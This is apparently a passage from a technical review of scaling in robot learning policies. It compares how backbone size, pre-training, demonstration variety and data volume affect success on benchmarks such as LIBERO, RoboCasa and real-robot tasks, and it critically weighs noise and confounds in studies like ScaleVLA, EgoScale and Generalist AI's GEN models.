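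Some of these differences are noise. Each SimplerEnv score comes from 96 rollouts, so the standard error of a gap is about 7 points. But each LIBERO-Long score comes from 500 rollouts, and the 2.1B model's lead of nearly 10 points over the 8.8B model is about three standard errors. The 31.1B model is a mixture of experts, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, so it is smaller in practice than its total suggests. Pre-training mattered much more consistently than size, since scores on CALVIN and SimplerEnv fell sharply when policies started from random parameters.

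Thiagarajan, Anirudh and Balaji (November 2026), in *What Transfers from Judging Grasps?*, used the same simple head with backbones from 2B to 8B parameters. Success on LIBERO's four groups of tasks was nearly the same at every size. They then trained the backbones to judge which of several similar grasps would work, and only afterwards taught them to act. With this extra training, the 2B backbone did better than the unmodified 8B one. They warn that capacity may still matter beyond 8B.

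They also measured the variation between training runs, which most size comparisons omit. With a 4B backbone and the simple head, average LIBERO success was 71.1%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points over three runs. Two runs of the same design would typically differ by about 3 points, so a gap of that size between two backbones trained once each is little evidence that one is better.

In *GigaBrain-0.7*, Ye, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared three backbones on real robots while choosing a design for their policy. The sizes include the action expert.

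| Task | PaliGemma2 (3.5B) | Qwen3.5 (5B) | Gemma 4 (8.5B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folding a shirt | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| Picking fruit | 88% | 12% | 92% |
| Clearing a desk | 50% | 60% | 100% |

The 8.5B policy's perfect desk score came from an easier version of the test, with a limited range of object positions. The policies also differed in image resolution, and the team typically ran only 10 to 20 trials per task. They describe the table as a way to choose a backbone, not a controlled study of scaling. They chose the smallest backbone because its policy was the only one that folded any shirts.

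With that backbone fixed, they increased the pre-training data, and validation loss fell with each increase. On real robots, fruit handling improved fairly smoothly with more robot data, while folding jumbled clothes improved much more sharply. Adding human demonstrations to 3,000 hours of robot data also helped, and the benefit remained after the team fine-tuned the policies on specific tasks.

### ScaleVLA: from 2B to 552B

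*ScaleVLA* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) has the widest comparison of backbone sizes. It uses six backbones: 2B and 32B versions of Qwen3-VL; 2B, 8B and 32B versions of Cosmos-Reason2; and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a mixture-of-experts model with 552 billion parameters.

They froze every backbone and trained only the action side, which consists of an adapter for the backbone's output, encoders for the robot's state and actions, and a 32-layer transformer that generates chunks of actions by flow matching. Its design and initial weights were the same for all backbones. Because the backbones were frozen, the team could compute their features once and reuse them, which makes training with a 552B backbone practical.

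The table gives average success rates in percent. LIBERO-PRO tests the LIBERO policies, without further training, on changed objects or scenes. RoboCasa tests kitchen tasks in unfamiliar kitchens, and the policies here trained on 100 demonstrations per task. DexJoCo has five tasks for two robot hands, with separate results for varying the objects and varying the whole scene.

| Backbone | LIBERO | LIBERO-PRO | RoboCasa | DexJoCo, objects vary | DexJoCo, whole scene varies |
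|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 2B | 91.2 | 29.3 | 45.2 | 31.9 | 22.1 |
| Cosmos-Reason2 2B | 90.7 | 23.3 | 42.8 | 37.1 | 20.7 |
| Cosmos-Reason2 8B | 93.7 | 31.3 | 45.6 | 38.1 | 21.1 |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 93.6 | 22.8 | 43.3 | 38.1 | 22.0 |
| Cosmos-Reason2 32B | 94.0 | 30.1 | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| DeepSeek 552B | 96.1 | 45.1 | 54.9 | 42.1 | 24.4 |

The 552B backbone has the highest average in every column. Its leads of 14 points on LIBERO-PRO and 9 on RoboCasa are far too large to come from trial noise, but when the whole DexJoCo scene varies, it leads the best smaller backbone by only 2.3 points, about one standard error. It also did worst on one DexJoCo task, using a microwave with varied objects, where it scored 73% and the others scored 81% to 89%.

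Between 2B and 32B, the results look much like those of VLM4VLA. Making Qwen3-VL 16 times larger raised its score by 2.4 points on LIBERO but lowered it by 6.5 on LIBERO-PRO and 1.9 on RoboCasa. The next step, to a 552B DeepSeek model, is about as large in relative terms and brought gains everywhere. But it also changed the model family and raised the input from 212 to 568 tokens per observation, at least on RoboCasa. The extra tokens may carry more visual detail. Yu and colleagues trained each policy once, and they didn't include a smaller DeepSeek model that could separate the effect of size from these other changes.

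### Do larger backbones need fewer demonstrations?

The team next trained policies on 5 to 50 demonstrations per task, using Cosmos-Reason2 at the three smaller sizes. The tasks came from two LIBERO groups, Goal and Long. Goal tests whether a policy follows the right instruction, and Long requires several steps. Each cell gives the success rates in percent for Goal, then Long.

| Demonstrations per task | 2B | 8B | 32B | 552B |
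|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 39 / 24 | 61 / 40 | 61 / 38 | 77 / 62 |
| 10 | 55 / 56 | 70 / 65 | 83 / 66 | 88 / 75 |
| 25 | 85 / 70 | 83 / 66 | 90 / 84 | 98 / 85 |
| 50 | 86 / 82 | 89 / 87 | 95 / 84 | 95 / 87 |

With five demonstrations, the 552B backbone leads the 2B one by 38 points on both groups. With 50, it matches the 32B backbone on Goal and the 8B one on Long. Yu and colleagues emphasise that the 552B policy with 10 demonstrations beat the 2B policy with 50, but this is true only on Goal (88% to 86%). On Long, the 552B policy lost (75% to 82%).

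Every policy in the table trained for 5,000 steps, which is too few for the small backbone. The team also trained the 2B and 552B policies for longer on five demonstrations. After 20,000 steps, the 2B policy reached 67% on Goal, and the gap shrank from 38 points to 10. On Long, the gap shrank from 38 points to 21, which is still large. So part of the large backbone's advantage is that the action side learns faster from its features, and that advantage would be smaller with longer training.

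### The charger test and the cost of speed

In the real-world test, a two-armed robot had to pick up a phone charger with its right arm and hand it to its left arm, which plugged it into a power strip. The policies learned from 171 full demonstrations and 132 recordings of the insertion alone. Each policy attempted 10 trials with the charger near its usual position and 15 with the charger or power strip moved.

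| Backbone | Usual position | Moved | Median time to insert the plug | Median delay per action chunk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos-Reason2 2B | 4 of 10 | 5 of 15 | 86 s | 311 ms |
| Backbone of π0.5 | 8 of 10 | 7 of 15 | 81 s | 262 ms |
| DeepSeek 552B | 9 of 10 | 8 of 15 | 58 s | 384 ms |

Over all 25 trials, the 552B policy succeeded 17 times and the 2B policy 9 times. By an exact test, two equally good policies would show a gap this large about 5% of the time. The policy with the π0.5 backbone succeeded 15 times, so the 552B policy's lead over it could easily be luck. The π0.5 backbone is about the same size as the 2B one but had already been trained on large amounts of robot data, which seems to have made up for most of the difference in size.

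The 2B and 552B policies also had almost identical errors on held-out recordings, at 0.0095 and 0.0094. If the difference in their behaviour is real, this is another case in which the error on recorded actions did not reflect it.

The 552B policy had the longest delay but finished fastest, because it aligned the plug with less fumbling. A 552B backbone is usable partly because the policy needs only the first half of its layers and a fraction of the parameters in them. The backbone also runs only once per action chunk, and a chunk can hold 16 actions or more. On RoboCasa, the median time per chunk was about 115 milliseconds with a 2B backbone, 142 with 32B and 216 with 552B, of which the action side took about 70 in every case.

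These times come from data-centre GPUs, one for each smaller backbone and four for the 552B one. Speed therefore limits size less than it did at the time of RT-2 if a robot has a good network connection to such hardware, but it still severely limits size if the robot has to carry its own computer.

### Why do the answers differ?

The most important difference between the two papers is probably that ScaleVLA froze its backbones and VLM4VLA trained them. A policy with a frozen backbone depends on whatever that backbone already extracts from an image, which can lower performance substantially. When Zhang and colleagues froze only the image encoder of a 7B Qwen2.5-VL, its CALVIN score fell from 4.06 to 2.82. The fully trained 3B version scored 3.86 with half as many trainable parameters as the partly frozen model.

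Their follow-up experiment suggests why. They trained a 4B backbone, including its image encoder, to predict actions in real robot recordings, then froze the encoder and trained the policy as before. Success on SimplerEnv was 46%, compared with 28% for a frozen encoder without this step. Ordinary vision-language training therefore seems to leave out visual information that control needs. A larger frozen backbone may capture more of this information, while a small one can learn it if its weights are also trained. Fine-tuning ScaleVLA's smaller backbones would test this explanation directly.

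Benchmarks also hide differences between policies when scores are close to the maximum. *What Makes an Efficient VLA?* (2026) reports several action-head designs that score about 98% on LIBERO. In ScaleVLA, all six backbones scored between 97% and 100% on two of LIBERO's four groups of tasks, so any effect of size had to come from the other two. But near-perfect scores can't explain the flat result in the grasp study, where the 4B policy with the simple head scored only 71%.

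Size mattered more in RT-2-X and ScaleVLA when the test conditions were unfamiliar, but larger Qwen3-VL models did no better on CALVIN, which also uses an unfamiliar scene. Differences in backbone quality may be hiding a modest benefit of size. KosMos-2 outscored much larger models on SimplerEnv, and LLaVA's 35-point lead over IDEFICS-1 in the OpenVLA tests is larger than most gaps between sizes in this section.

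The action module can matter more than the backbone. ScaleVLA and VLM4VLA both used the 2B Qwen3-VL on LIBERO-Long. ScaleVLA scored 78% with the backbone frozen, while VLM4VLA scored 56% with full training. ScaleVLA has a much more elaborate action module and also receives the robot's joint state, which VLM4VLA deliberately withheld. In the grasp study, replacing the simple head with a more complex action module raised average LIBERO success from 71% to 98% with the same 4B backbone. *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) describes a version of OpenVLA that keeps the 7B backbone but outputs continuous actions, among other changes, and scores 97% on LIBERO, up from the original's 77%.

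These comparisons change the action module's design, so they don't isolate the effect of its size. Park and Levine's simulated robot policies kept improving as they grew, up to a size larger than π0's entire action expert. ScaleVLA and VLM4VLA each kept the action module fixed while the backbone grew, so they can't show whether a larger action module would have improved results with the smaller backbones.

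## Does the gain come from more data rather than a larger model?

More data has improved cloned policies more reliably than more parameters, as long as the new data covers new situations. There is also evidence that small models stop improving at a point where larger ones continue to improve, but the strongest claim of this kind comes from a company describing its own product. Few teams have varied both model size and data in the same study, which is the only way to separate their effects.

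### Why the two are hard to separate

In the scaling formula from the first section, Loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E, the A/N^α term shrinks as the model grows and the B/D^β term shrinks as the data grows. The table below uses invented numbers. E is 1, the other two terms each start at 0.4, and both exponents are 0.3, so ten times the parameters or ten times the data halves the matching term.

| Loss | 1 unit of data | 10 units | 100 units |
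|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 1.8 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| 10 times larger | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| 100 times larger | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.2 |

The small model's loss can't fall below 1.4, however much data it gets. Someone who trained only that model might conclude that data had stopped helping. Most projects increase model size and data together, so their loss falls along the diagonal from 1.8 to 1.4 to 1.2. These results show a good gain from scaling, but not how much of it came from the added parameters.

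The formula also leaves out overfitting, because it assumes fresh data. A team with few demonstrations trains on them many times, and a large model may memorise them. The bottom-left loss could then be well above 1.5. Adding data would appear to help the large model a great deal, partly because its loss was so high to begin with.

To separate the two effects, a team has to fill in the whole grid, training each of several model sizes on several amounts of data. By the approximation C = 6ND, the nine runs above need only 22% more compute than the three on the diagonal, since the largest model on the largest dataset uses most of the total. Testing is more demanding, because a robotics team needs hundreds of rollouts per cell to detect a 10-point difference.

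VPT changed model size only at the last point of its data curve, so it didn't test a full grid of model sizes and dataset sizes. Yue and colleagues did, using recordings of video games.

### A small grid from driving

In *DriveVLA-W0*, Li, Shang and colleagues (2025) trained two sizes of TransFuser on three amounts of private driving data. TransFuser is a network that plans a car's next three seconds from a camera image. The numbers are the average distance, in metres, between the planned and recorded positions.

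| Model | 70,000 frames | 700,000 frames | 70 million frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million parameters | 2.59 | 1.75 | 1.26 |
| 7 billion parameters | 2.58 | 2.14 | 1.22 |

A thousand times more data halved the error for both networks. Making the network 140 times larger changed the error by 3% or less at the two ends of the data range and increased it by 22% in the middle. The larger network's plans also led to more collisions when it was trained on 700,000 and 70 million frames. The test had only 100 scenarios, so the small differences may be noise. The networks also use different image encoders, and the larger network's encoder had already learned from a huge collection of photographs, which should have helped it.

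Li and colleagues also trained two vision-language models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, to predict the driver's actions. As the training data grew from 700,000 to 70 million frames, the 8B model's error fell only from 1.54 to 1.48 metres. They attribute this plateau to a "supervision deficit", meaning that a few numbers describing the car's path give a very large network little to learn from. Pearce and colleagues made a similar point about their token design. But the 7B model's error fell further, from 1.42 to 1.11 metres.

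Training the 8B model to predict camera images as well cut its error on 70 million frames from 1.48 to 1.06 metres. The same change improved the 7B model's accuracy by only 4%, but reduced its collision rate by 16%. The recordings and backbones stayed the same, so a plateau in a data curve can come from the training objective, even when the model is large enough and the data plentiful.

More data even made some models worse in one of their experiments. They pre-trained models on a large set of ordinary driving and then fine-tuned them on a smaller benchmark of difficult manoeuvres. When trained only on actions, the 7B TransFuser and the 8B vision-language model did worse with the extra data than without it. Li and colleagues think these models overfitted to the way people drive in ordinary traffic.

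### New places or more repetitions?

Counting frames or hours treats all data as equally useful. Lin, Hu and colleagues (2024) tested this assumption in *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*. They collected more than 40,000 demonstrations with hand-held grippers and used behaviour cloning to train single-task policies, mainly for pouring from a bottle into a mug and placing a computer mouse on its pad. They then ran more than 15,000 rollouts on real robots, testing the policies only in places or with objects absent from the training data.

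In their main experiment, they recorded each task in 32 environments, with a different object in each and about 120 demonstrations per environment. They trained policies on 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 of these environments, using between a small fraction and all of the demonstrations from each. Testers scored each step of a rollout from 0 to 3, and the team rescaled the total so that a perfect score is 1. The team picked the policy for each rollout at random to keep the scoring fair.

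The gap between the policy's score and 1 shrank roughly as a power law in the number of environments and objects. The fit has two constants and only six points, too few to also estimate a floor. The team predicts that the mouse task would need 1,191 environment-object pairs to reach a score of 0.99, but hasn't tested this. In a separate test with 32 pairs, the mouse policy scored 0.933. A power law through that score and the prediction has an exponent of about −0.5, so four times as many pairs would roughly halve the gap.

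Extra demonstrations in the same places stopped helping after about 50 per pair, whether there were 8, 16 or 32 pairs. The team then tried 32 pairs with 50 demonstrations each on two new tasks, and four people collected the data in one afternoon. In eight unfamiliar environments, the robot folded towels successfully in 87.5% of attempts and unplugged a charger in 90%.

The same network kept improving when new demonstrations came from new places, so the plateau at 50 demonstrations per place doesn't mean it had reached its capacity. In the scaling formula, D should probably count distinct situations more than recorded hours. But the tasks were short and simple, and Lin and colleagues expect that more dexterous ones may need more demonstrations per place.

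They also tested model size, though only on the pouring task and with one amount of data. Their policy has an image encoder, which interprets the camera picture, and an action network, which produces the movements.

| Part enlarged | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image encoder | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Action network | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.83 |

Enlarging the image encoder helped a lot, but enlarging the action network didn't. All three encoders were pre-trained on large collections of photographs, so the larger ones may also have had better visual knowledge. Pre-training was essential, since the large encoder scored 0.03 without it. The results for the action network differ from those of Park and Levine, whose policies kept improving with size. Lin and colleagues suggest that their small action network may already have had enough capacity for these movements.

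The team used the large encoder for all the data experiments so that capacity wouldn't limit the results. The whole policy has more than 396 million parameters. They compared encoder sizes on only one dataset, so the results don't show whether a policy with the small encoder would have stopped benefiting from new environments sooner.

### Twenty thousand hours of human hands

Videos of people working with their hands can supply far more variety than robot recordings. In *EgoScale*, Zheng, Niu and colleagues (2026) collected 20,854 hours of video from head-mounted cameras, covering 9,869 scenes and about 43,000 objects. They used software to estimate wrist and finger movements and trained a vision-language-action model to predict them. They then fine-tuned the model for a robot with 22 movable joints in each hand, usually using only 100 robot demonstrations per task.

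They pre-trained versions on 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 10,000 and 20,000 hours. The lowest validation loss that each version reached followed this formula almost exactly (R² = 0.998):

L = 0.024 − 0.003 · ln(D)

The loss falls from 0.024 at 1,000 hours of data to 0.015 at 20,000, and each doubling of the data lowers it by about 0.002. These figures assume that D is in thousands of hours, which it must be. The paper defines D as the number of hours, but the loss would then be negative above about 3,000 hours, which is impossible for a squared error.

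Even so, the line can't continue for ever, because it reaches a loss of zero at about 3 million hours. A power law through the same two endpoints stays within 3% of the line over the whole tested range, but at a million hours it gives a loss of 0.008 while the line gives 0.003. Zheng and colleagues are cautious about predicting beyond 20,000 hours.

The robots also improved on five difficult tasks, such as sorting cards and moving liquid with a syringe. The average share of the task they completed rose from 0.30 to 0.71, with no sign of levelling off. Each condition had two trained policies, and each policy made about ten attempts at each task. This is good evidence that much more human data can make a cloned policy perform better. The evidence that validation loss predicts robot performance is weaker, because it rests on five versions, and both loss and performance improved with more hours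 of data.

Every version had the same architecture, a vision-language backbone with a separate action network, similar to NVIDIA's GR00T N1. The team didn't vary its size, and they list scaling data and model capacity together as an open direction. The fixed size may have made the data curve steeper, because the versions trained on 1,000 and 2,000 hours overfitted and a smaller network might have done better. Variety probably also grew with hours, since more hours of video from many workplaces usually include more scenes and objects. The study therefore can't separate the effect of new situations from that of repetition, which Lin and colleagues did.

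A small amount of closely matched data also mattered. The team added about 50 hours of people and 4 hours of robots doing similar tabletop tasks, recorded with the same camera set-up. After training on this data and the large human dataset, the policy learned to fold a shirt from 100 human demonstrations and one robot demonstration, and succeeded in 88% of attempts. Policies that lacked either dataset failed.

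### Do small models stop absorbing data?

The robotics company Generalist AI makes the strongest claim that larger models help. Its *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* (November 2025) compares models with 1, 6 and 7 billion parameters. The company had 270,000 hours of recorded manipulation at the time, about 13 times as much as EgoScale. It plotted the models' error in predicting the next action, on a long task left out of the training data, against training compute.

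The 1B model stopped improving early, while the 6B and 7B models kept improving, and the 7B model did best. Generalist AI compares the 1B model's plateau to "ossification", a term from language-model research for a model that further training can hardly change. It calls the difference between the sizes a "phase transition", as if a model had to reach a certain size to use so much data.

The result doesn't require a threshold. In the invented grid above, the small model also levels off first, although the formula is smooth. The company tested one small model and two large ones of nearly the same size, 6B and 7B. Models of 2, 3 and 4 billion parameters would show whether the change is sudden. Repeated data is another possible cause. To use the same compute as the 7B model, the 1B model has to process seven times as many examples, and the company doesn't say whether the recordings had begun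 to repeat.

The company is also reporting on its own product, and it has not published the models or data that outsiders would need to check the comparison. It has a large commercial stake in the idea that its approach scales. Investors put $400 million into the company in June 2026 (Dotson, 2026, *Generalist AI raises $400M at $2B valuation to build general intelligence*).

Generalist AI fine-tuned GEN-0 models that had been pre-trained on different amounts of data, and those with more pre-training data had lower prediction error on all 16 groups of tasks. They also succeeded more often on real robots, in tests where the evaluators didn't know which model was running. The company concludes that the quality and diversity of data matter more than volume, based on a comparison of eight datasets. But it doesn't give the datasets' sizes, and the resulting prediction errors on dexterity tasks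 differ by less than 5%.

Generalist AI announced GEN-1, the successor to GEN-0, in April 2026. Across three tasks (servicing robot vacuum cleaners, folding boxes and packing phones), GEN-1 succeeds in 99% of attempts on average, compared with 64% for GEN-0 and 19% for a model with no pre-training. GEN-1 had more than 500,000 hours of data, but it also had more compute, better algorithms and reinforcement learning, and the announcement gives no parameter count. It is therefore unclear which change contributed most to the improvement.

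Generalist AI released its next model, GEN-1.5, in August 2026, when it had been in pre-training for more than eight months. *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* reports that the robot can copy a short task after a single demonstration, with no further training. It succeeded in 59% of attempts across ten simple tasks, and in 83% after ten training steps on five minutes of data per task. Gato's team had hoped for this ability to learn from a demonstration without further training in 2022, but Gato's context was too short, whereas GEN-1.5 has 30 seconds of memory.

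In the dispute over Gato, Gwern expected learning from a prompt to appear with more scale, and GEN-1.5 bears this out. It doesn't show that the model's size was responsible, because the company changed the architecture and algorithms during training and again gives no parameter count.

### When more driving data stopped helping

*What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (Jeon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared behaviour cloning with reinforcement learning in simulated traffic, using nine-second scenes from Waymo's public recordings. The cloned policy learned from the recorded drivers, and the reinforcement-learning policy learned by driving in the simulator. The table gives the percentage of vehicles with each outcome on new scenes, averaged over three training runs.

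| Training scenes | BC: collided | BC: left the road | BC: reached goal | RL: collided | RL: left the road | RL: reached goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 18.3 | 35.2 | 30.2 | 9.1 | 8.8 | 49.1 |
| 1,000 | 10.7 | 11.4 | 54.3 | 6.0 | 7.7 | 87.5 |
| 10,000 | 7.3 | 6.7 | 61.5 | 2.3 | 3.4 | 98.9 |
| 20,000 | 6.0 | 7.7 | 70.9 | Not trained | Not trained | Not trained |
| 80,000 | 7.3 | 6.5 | 58.7 | Not trained | Not trained | Not trained |

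The cloned policy stopped improving at about 20,000 scenes. With 10,000 scenes, the reinforcement-learning policy collided about a third as often as the cloned policy did with 80,000.

A lack of varied data doesn't explain the plateau well. At 80,000 scenes, the cloned policy's collision rate was 7.6% on its training scenes and 7.3% on new ones. Since it drove no better on familiar scenes, it won't gain much from more scenes of the same kind.

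The cloned policy's small size might explain the plateau. It has only 1.4 million parameters, and the team didn't try a larger one. Baniodeh and colleagues increased both model size, up to 118 million parameters, and the amount of data, and saw continued gains in simulated driving. The reinforcement-learning policy has only 1.2 million parameters, so a network of this size can drive well in the simulator, but it may still be too small to reproduce the varied behaviour of thousands of human drivers.

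The result also fits a weakness of behaviour cloning. The human drivers in the recordings rarely crash, so the clone's collisions probably come from compounding error. More recordings of ordinary driving add few examples of recovery, whereas a policy trained in a simulator learns from its own mistakes. The simulator-trained policy had also gathered about a billion steps, compared with the clone's 34 million recorded examples.

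Reinforcement learning didn't fix every problem. Jeon and colleagues trained simple classifiers on each network's internal activity to test whether it contained predictions of where other cars would go. In both policies, the signal for a car they were about to hit became strong only in the last second before the collision. Both also drove worse when the team removed the other cars, which should have made the task easier. This looks like causal confusion, and it became milder with more data.

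The comparison favours reinforcement learning in one respect, because the tests measure whether the policy reaches its goal and avoids collisions. That is closer to what the reinforcement learning policy trained for than to the clone's training, which was to match human actions. The simulator also left out traffic lights. Even so, the gap is large, and it agrees with VPT, which made diamond pickaxes only after reinforcement learning. In both cases the better policy needed a simulated world where mistakes did no harm, which a robot in a real kitchen doesn't have.

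### Variety or capacity?

Many roboticists think that a shortage of varied data is the bottleneck. Potter (2026), in *How to Train Your Robot*, compares robotics with language modelling. GPT-3 learned from about 300 billion tokens of text, and Epoch AI has estimated that around 300 trillion tokens of good text exist. Robotics has no comparable public collection, and recording demonstrations requires both a robot and a person to steer it.

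If gains come mainly from more varied data, that explains why Lin and colleagues' policies improved with demonstrations from new places but not with repeated demonstrations in the same place. It also explains why RT-2 beat the much smaller RT-1 only in unfamiliar conditions, if web pre-training supplied the variety that the robot data lacked. The similar results for backbones between 2B and 32B parameters also fit this view, if the robot data limited them all.

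Others argue that model size limits performance once data is plentiful. This would explain the result for GEN-0's 1B model, why larger models pulled ahead with more data in Yue and colleagues' grid, and why RT-1-X's success on kitchen tasks fell after it trained on data from many robots. The compute-optimal exponents also imply that a growing dataset needs a growing model. The clearest result against this position is the driving grid from Li and colleagues, where the 7B network was hardly better than the 50M one even with 70 million frames, although that grid measured planned paths, not actual driving.

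Both positions can be right, for teams with different amounts of data. Generalist AI, which has hundreds of thousands of hours of data, says that data no longer limits robotics. A laboratory with a few thousand demonstrations from one room probably gains more by recording in a second room than by doubling the size of its network.

A team can get a first indication of what limits a policy by testing it on both its training tasks and new ones. RT-2 did much worse in new conditions than on training tasks, which suggests that its data lacked variety. RT-1-X did worse than RT-1 even on familiar kitchen tasks, which may mean that the model was too small. Jeon and colleagues' clone did equally poorly on training and new scenes, so it was limited by its size, its inputs or the method of copying. Generalist AI published its comparison of model sizes only for a task outside the training data, so this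 check isn't possible for GEN-0.
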